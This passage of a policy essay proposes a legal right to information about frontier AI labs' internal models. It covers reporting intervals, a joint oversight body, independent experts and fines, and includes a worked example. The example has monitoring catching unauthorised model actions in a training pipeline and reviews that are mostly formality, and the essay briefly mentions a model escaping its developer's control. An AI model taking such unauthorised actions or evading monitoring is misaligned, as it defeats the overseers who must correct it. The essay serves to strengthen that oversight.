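Internal models have no launch date, so the law has to set the reporting dates. If a lab changes how it uses a model on a random day, outsiders wait an average of 45 days to read about it if reports appear every 90 days, about three months if they are half-yearly, and six months if they are yearly. The Great American AI Act, a House bill from June 2026, provided for half-yearly audits of frontier labs, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 90-day interval that Charnock and colleagues propose suits constantly changing models better.

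Even 45 days is too long for a major change, which needs its own notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs complete a risk assessment each time they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model, in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The notice could go out with that assessment. But a lab could avoid a trigger based on new models by calling a model an update, as France Télévisions did with its chatbot. The law should therefore also list changes in use, such as:

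- The model starts doing AI research or changing the training pipeline.
- It gains access to the live internet or to outsiders' systems.
- It may run for much longer without a human steering it.
- People stop reviewing work that they used to review.

The law could borrow the TUC's technique and treat these changes as significant unless the lab proves otherwise. A trial should count as soon as the model works on real systems. Incidents need a separate deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, and the lab should tell the people affected as well as the state.

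The law should also prevent vague reports by specifying each figure and how to calculate it, so that readers can compare one quarter with the next. A lab that lacks a figure should have to write "not measured" and give a date by which it will measure it. Otherwise, a lab could avoid disclosing a figure by not measuring it.

### Who sees what, and who checks it

The recipients would be the regulator, the joint body of affected groups described in the previous section, and the public. The Oxford blueprint would give worker representatives the unredacted text. That is sensible for shift-planning software but risky when the text describes an unfixed weakness in a lab's monitoring. A law for labs therefore needs a fourth recipient, a small group of experts who read the security-critical parts and tell the joint body how serious any weaknesses described there are.

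The lab should pay for these experts but not choose them. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed drafting a federal AI bill that it had pitched to members of Congress. The draft would let labs pay their evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an evaluator also wants next year's contract. Suppose the contract is worth $2 million a year, the lab chooses its own evaluator, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 40 per cent. A harsh report then costs the evaluator $600,000 in expected revenue, even though no payment depends on the result. If all labs paid a levy and the joint body appointed the experts, most of this pressure would disappear.

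The lab would have to give a reason and an end date for every passage it marked secret. Disputes about secrecy need a quick decision, so the law could provide for an adjudicator with security clearance to read the disputed passage and rule within ten working days. The passage should stay secret until the ruling, because nobody can undo publication. This delay would give labs an unfair advantage if a case took a year, but ten days is tolerable.

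### Time to object

European Works Councils often hear about decisions too late to influence them. To avoid the same problem, the law could require a lab to notify the joint body of a major change 30 days before making it. The lab would also have to answer the body's opinion in writing, with reasons, before going ahead. These two duties would technically turn an information right into a consultation right, but the lab would still decide alone.

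The 30-day wait would not always slow the lab down. Amodei has proposed a separate waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. This is meant to stop AI from building its own successors without human understanding. If the lab notified the joint body on the first day of that period, the body could give its opinion and receive an answer before the period ended. Security fixes should be exempt from the 30-day wait, but the lab should give notice of them afterwards.

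When fines are small, a lab can gain by handing over information late. For a lab with an annual turnover of $10 billion, a daily fine of 0.01 per cent of that turnover would be $1 million, which is California's maximum for an entire violation. The joint body should be able to sue for the fine itself, since a regulator may not bother.

The law can also start the 30 days only when the joint body has a complete notice. A lab that sends a late or vague notice then delays its own project, even if nobody sues.

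The law should penalize false figures more heavily than late ones. Otherwise a lab in a hurry would do better to invent a number than to admit it didn't have one. A named executive should sign each statement, and the penalty for a knowingly false figure should be several times the penalty for the longest likely delay.

### A 90-day statement on an internal model

Suppose a lab with a turnover of $10 billion uses an internal model to write and test code for training its next model. Its statement for January to March is due on 10 April and contains these facts:

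- 900 employees can use the model, which may work for up to 20 hours without human steering.
- The model made 12,000 changes to the training pipeline. Experts reviewed 7,200 of them, or 60 per cent, down from 80 per cent in the previous quarter.
- The lab's monitoring detected 24 unauthorised actions. It also caught 160 of the 200 simulated ones that the lab staged as a test.
- From 1 June the lab plans to let the model change one part of the pipeline without any review.

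| Recipient | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The main figures, the joint body's opinion and the lab's reply | Send questions to the joint body |
| The joint body | Also the June plan, figures for each type of task, a description of each incident and the expected effects on jobs | Question the responsible manager, get written answers within ten working days and publish an opinion |
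| The body's experts | Also the raw records, unfixed weaknesses and the parts of the pipeline that nobody reviews | Choose records at random, interview engineers and report their conclusions to the body |
| The regulator | Everything | Demand more, impose fines and, if the law allows, stop the model |

The joint body would first consider the two monitoring figures together. The monitoring detected 24 real unauthorised actions, and it caught 80 per cent of the simulated ones. If it catches real ones at the same rate, there were about 30 in total. Real ones may be harder to spot, so the true number could be higher.

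The body might then ask what the lab counts as a review, because one of its members, an engineer at the lab, has heard that colleagues approve changes without reading them. The experts pick 300 of the 7,200 reviewed changes at random and find that the reviewer approved 90 of them within ten seconds. This suggests that about 30 per cent of the reviews were a formality, give or take five percentage points. People therefore properly checked at most about 42 per cent of the changes, compared with the reported 60 per cent.

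The body can publish the 42 per cent figure because it would not help a saboteur decide where to strike, but the records stay with the experts. On 5 May the body advises the lab to keep reviewing everything until the reviews are genuine. The lab has to reply before 1 June. It may refuse, but the public can read its reasons, and the regulator can decide whether to intervene.

If the statement had arrived on 24 April, 14 days late, the lab would owe $14 million. If it had arrived on time but said only that experts reviewed "most significant changes", the joint body could reject it as incomplete, and the lab could appeal to the adjudicator. If the lab lost and supplied the number on 12 May, it would owe $32 million for 32 days, and the June change could not start before 11 June. A lab racing a rival might still accept the fine and the delay, so the regulator should also be able to suspend a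 project when a statement is seriously overdue.

### What unions, labs and researchers would say

Unions have good reasons to prefer bargaining. Deutsche Telekom's works council had a veto when it won limits on monitoring, whereas the weaker rights in Finland's 2008 reform had no measurable effect on wages. Passing a weak right could also reduce the political will for a stronger one, because the government can then tell unions it has dealt with the matter.

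But a union bargains for its own members, and a model's release also affects hospitals, schools and many others who take no part in the bargaining. It would make sense to strengthen bargaining over how employers use AI and to give information about the lab's risks to a body that represents more of the people affected. The law should leave stronger rights intact, as Adams-Prassl recommends in treating information and consultation as a minimum.

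Labs would worry about leaks and delay, with some justification. If a lab makes four major changes a year and waits 30 days for each, without overlap, it spends 120 days a year waiting, while a competitor in a country without such a law has no such wait. Letting the waiting periods overlap would shorten the delay but not remove it. Delay is not always safer, since a new model may be better at finding security flaws or monitoring other models. And if someone leaks a weakness in a lab's safeguards, the public may suffer more than the lab.

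Many governance researchers would send the sensitive details only to experts. Even METR's specialists needed the internal version of Anthropic's risk report to judge the company's monitoring, and lay readers would have found the monitoring harder to judge. Each lay recipient also adds a possible leak. These are convincing reasons to keep raw records away from most members of a joint body, but they don't settle who should appoint the experts.

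### Regulators and evaluators inside labs

Three bills before Congress would go well beyond information rights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the labs | Binding safety standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of development |
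| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A lab needs approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have both granted the power to block models and overridden such laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

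The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In the example, CAISI could therefore order the lab to review at least 80 per cent of changes, which the joint body could only request.

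*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. A duty to report requires no new safety standards, so Congress could introduce it first. A lab could then send six quarterly statements during those 18 months, and the regulator could use them to decide what to test.

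*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan that is similar in many respects, with five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a lab's safety practices work as the lab says they do. The government could block internal training and deployment as well as releases.

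Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep existing liability for harm. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, also supports evaluators inside labs, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

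Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support the assessments, tests, evaluators and blocking power. They estimate that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and they would prefer a longer wait. They also expect disputes over blocking, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A regulator facing such a dispute will hear a great deal from the lab, which has the most to lose, and should also hear from other people.

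These plans have a large advantage over an information right, because they let someone stop the model. Evaluators who work inside a lab every day would also notice more than a body that receives a statement every 90 days. But Hashim and colleagues mention no role for workers or other affected groups in any of the three bills. If the evaluators report only to the government, the public has to trust the government to act.

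### Auditors, investors and the public

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed with the White House to hire third-party auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They will also set minimum internal standards by the end of January and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

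Auditors have skills that a joint body lacks, and they can apply the same method to every lab. A good audit also spares the lab from showing its secrets to dozens of people. But someone has to check the auditors. The chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman raises this problem in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), although her company sells AI audits and would presumably benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out.

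Financial auditing has had the same problem. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000 for auditing and consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditors of listed companies. AI labs could go a step further and let an outside body choose their auditors.

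Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators who find certain kinds of imminent danger to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait seven weeks before the 72 hours began. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator discovers the danger.

The advantage of disclosure to investors is that they can replace a board or refuse to provide more money, and executives who mislead them risk expensive lawsuits. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may not include harm to outsiders. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion faces claims of $50 million because its model destroyed a hospital's records. Few shareholders would notice claims worth 0.01 per cent of the lab's value. Investors may also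 gain from the early release that worries everyone else.

Public reporting costs the least of any check and is the hardest to capture, because nobody decides who may read the reports. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve companies' safety frameworks only because the companies had published them. Journalists and rival labs would also read the reports, and some would find mistakes that a small body had missed. But a public report has to leave out security-critical details, and nobody has to answer readers' questions. Public reporting is therefore a useful part of an information right but a poor replacement for the rest.

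### When another check fails

Labs can influence the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Bot Mutiny explains that under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Amodei published his more demanding principles about six weeks later. Although principles are easier to support than the text of a law, the company may have changed its mind.

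Governments have conflicts of interest too. The Pentagon uses Google's models for classified work, and a regulator in the Commerce Department may hesitate to block a model that another department wants.

Evaluators inside a company can also grow too close to it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The US House transport committee later found that the aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, some of whom knew about problems and did not report them to the regulator. An important difference is that embedded evaluators would not work for the lab, but they would share its offices and might hope for a job there.

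A joint body could make such failures visible. If its experts warned about the missing reviews in the example and the regulator did nothing, the body could publish the warning. The law should also require the regulator to explain within 30 days why it had not acted. These measures would be especially useful under a government reluctant to enforce its own rules, though a determined government could ignore the criticism or repeal the law.

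How much the second check adds depends on where it gets its information. Suppose the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous practice and the joint body has a 70 per cent chance. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is

*0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent*

But if the body reads only the statement the regulator has read, it will tend to miss the same things, and the combined chance will stay close to 30 per cent. The body therefore needs its own sources, such as engineers, data workers and customers' employees who can say when the lab's statement doesn't match what they see.

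The joint body should not replace a regulator, because it cannot stop a model and its members may worry more about jobs than about rare dangers.
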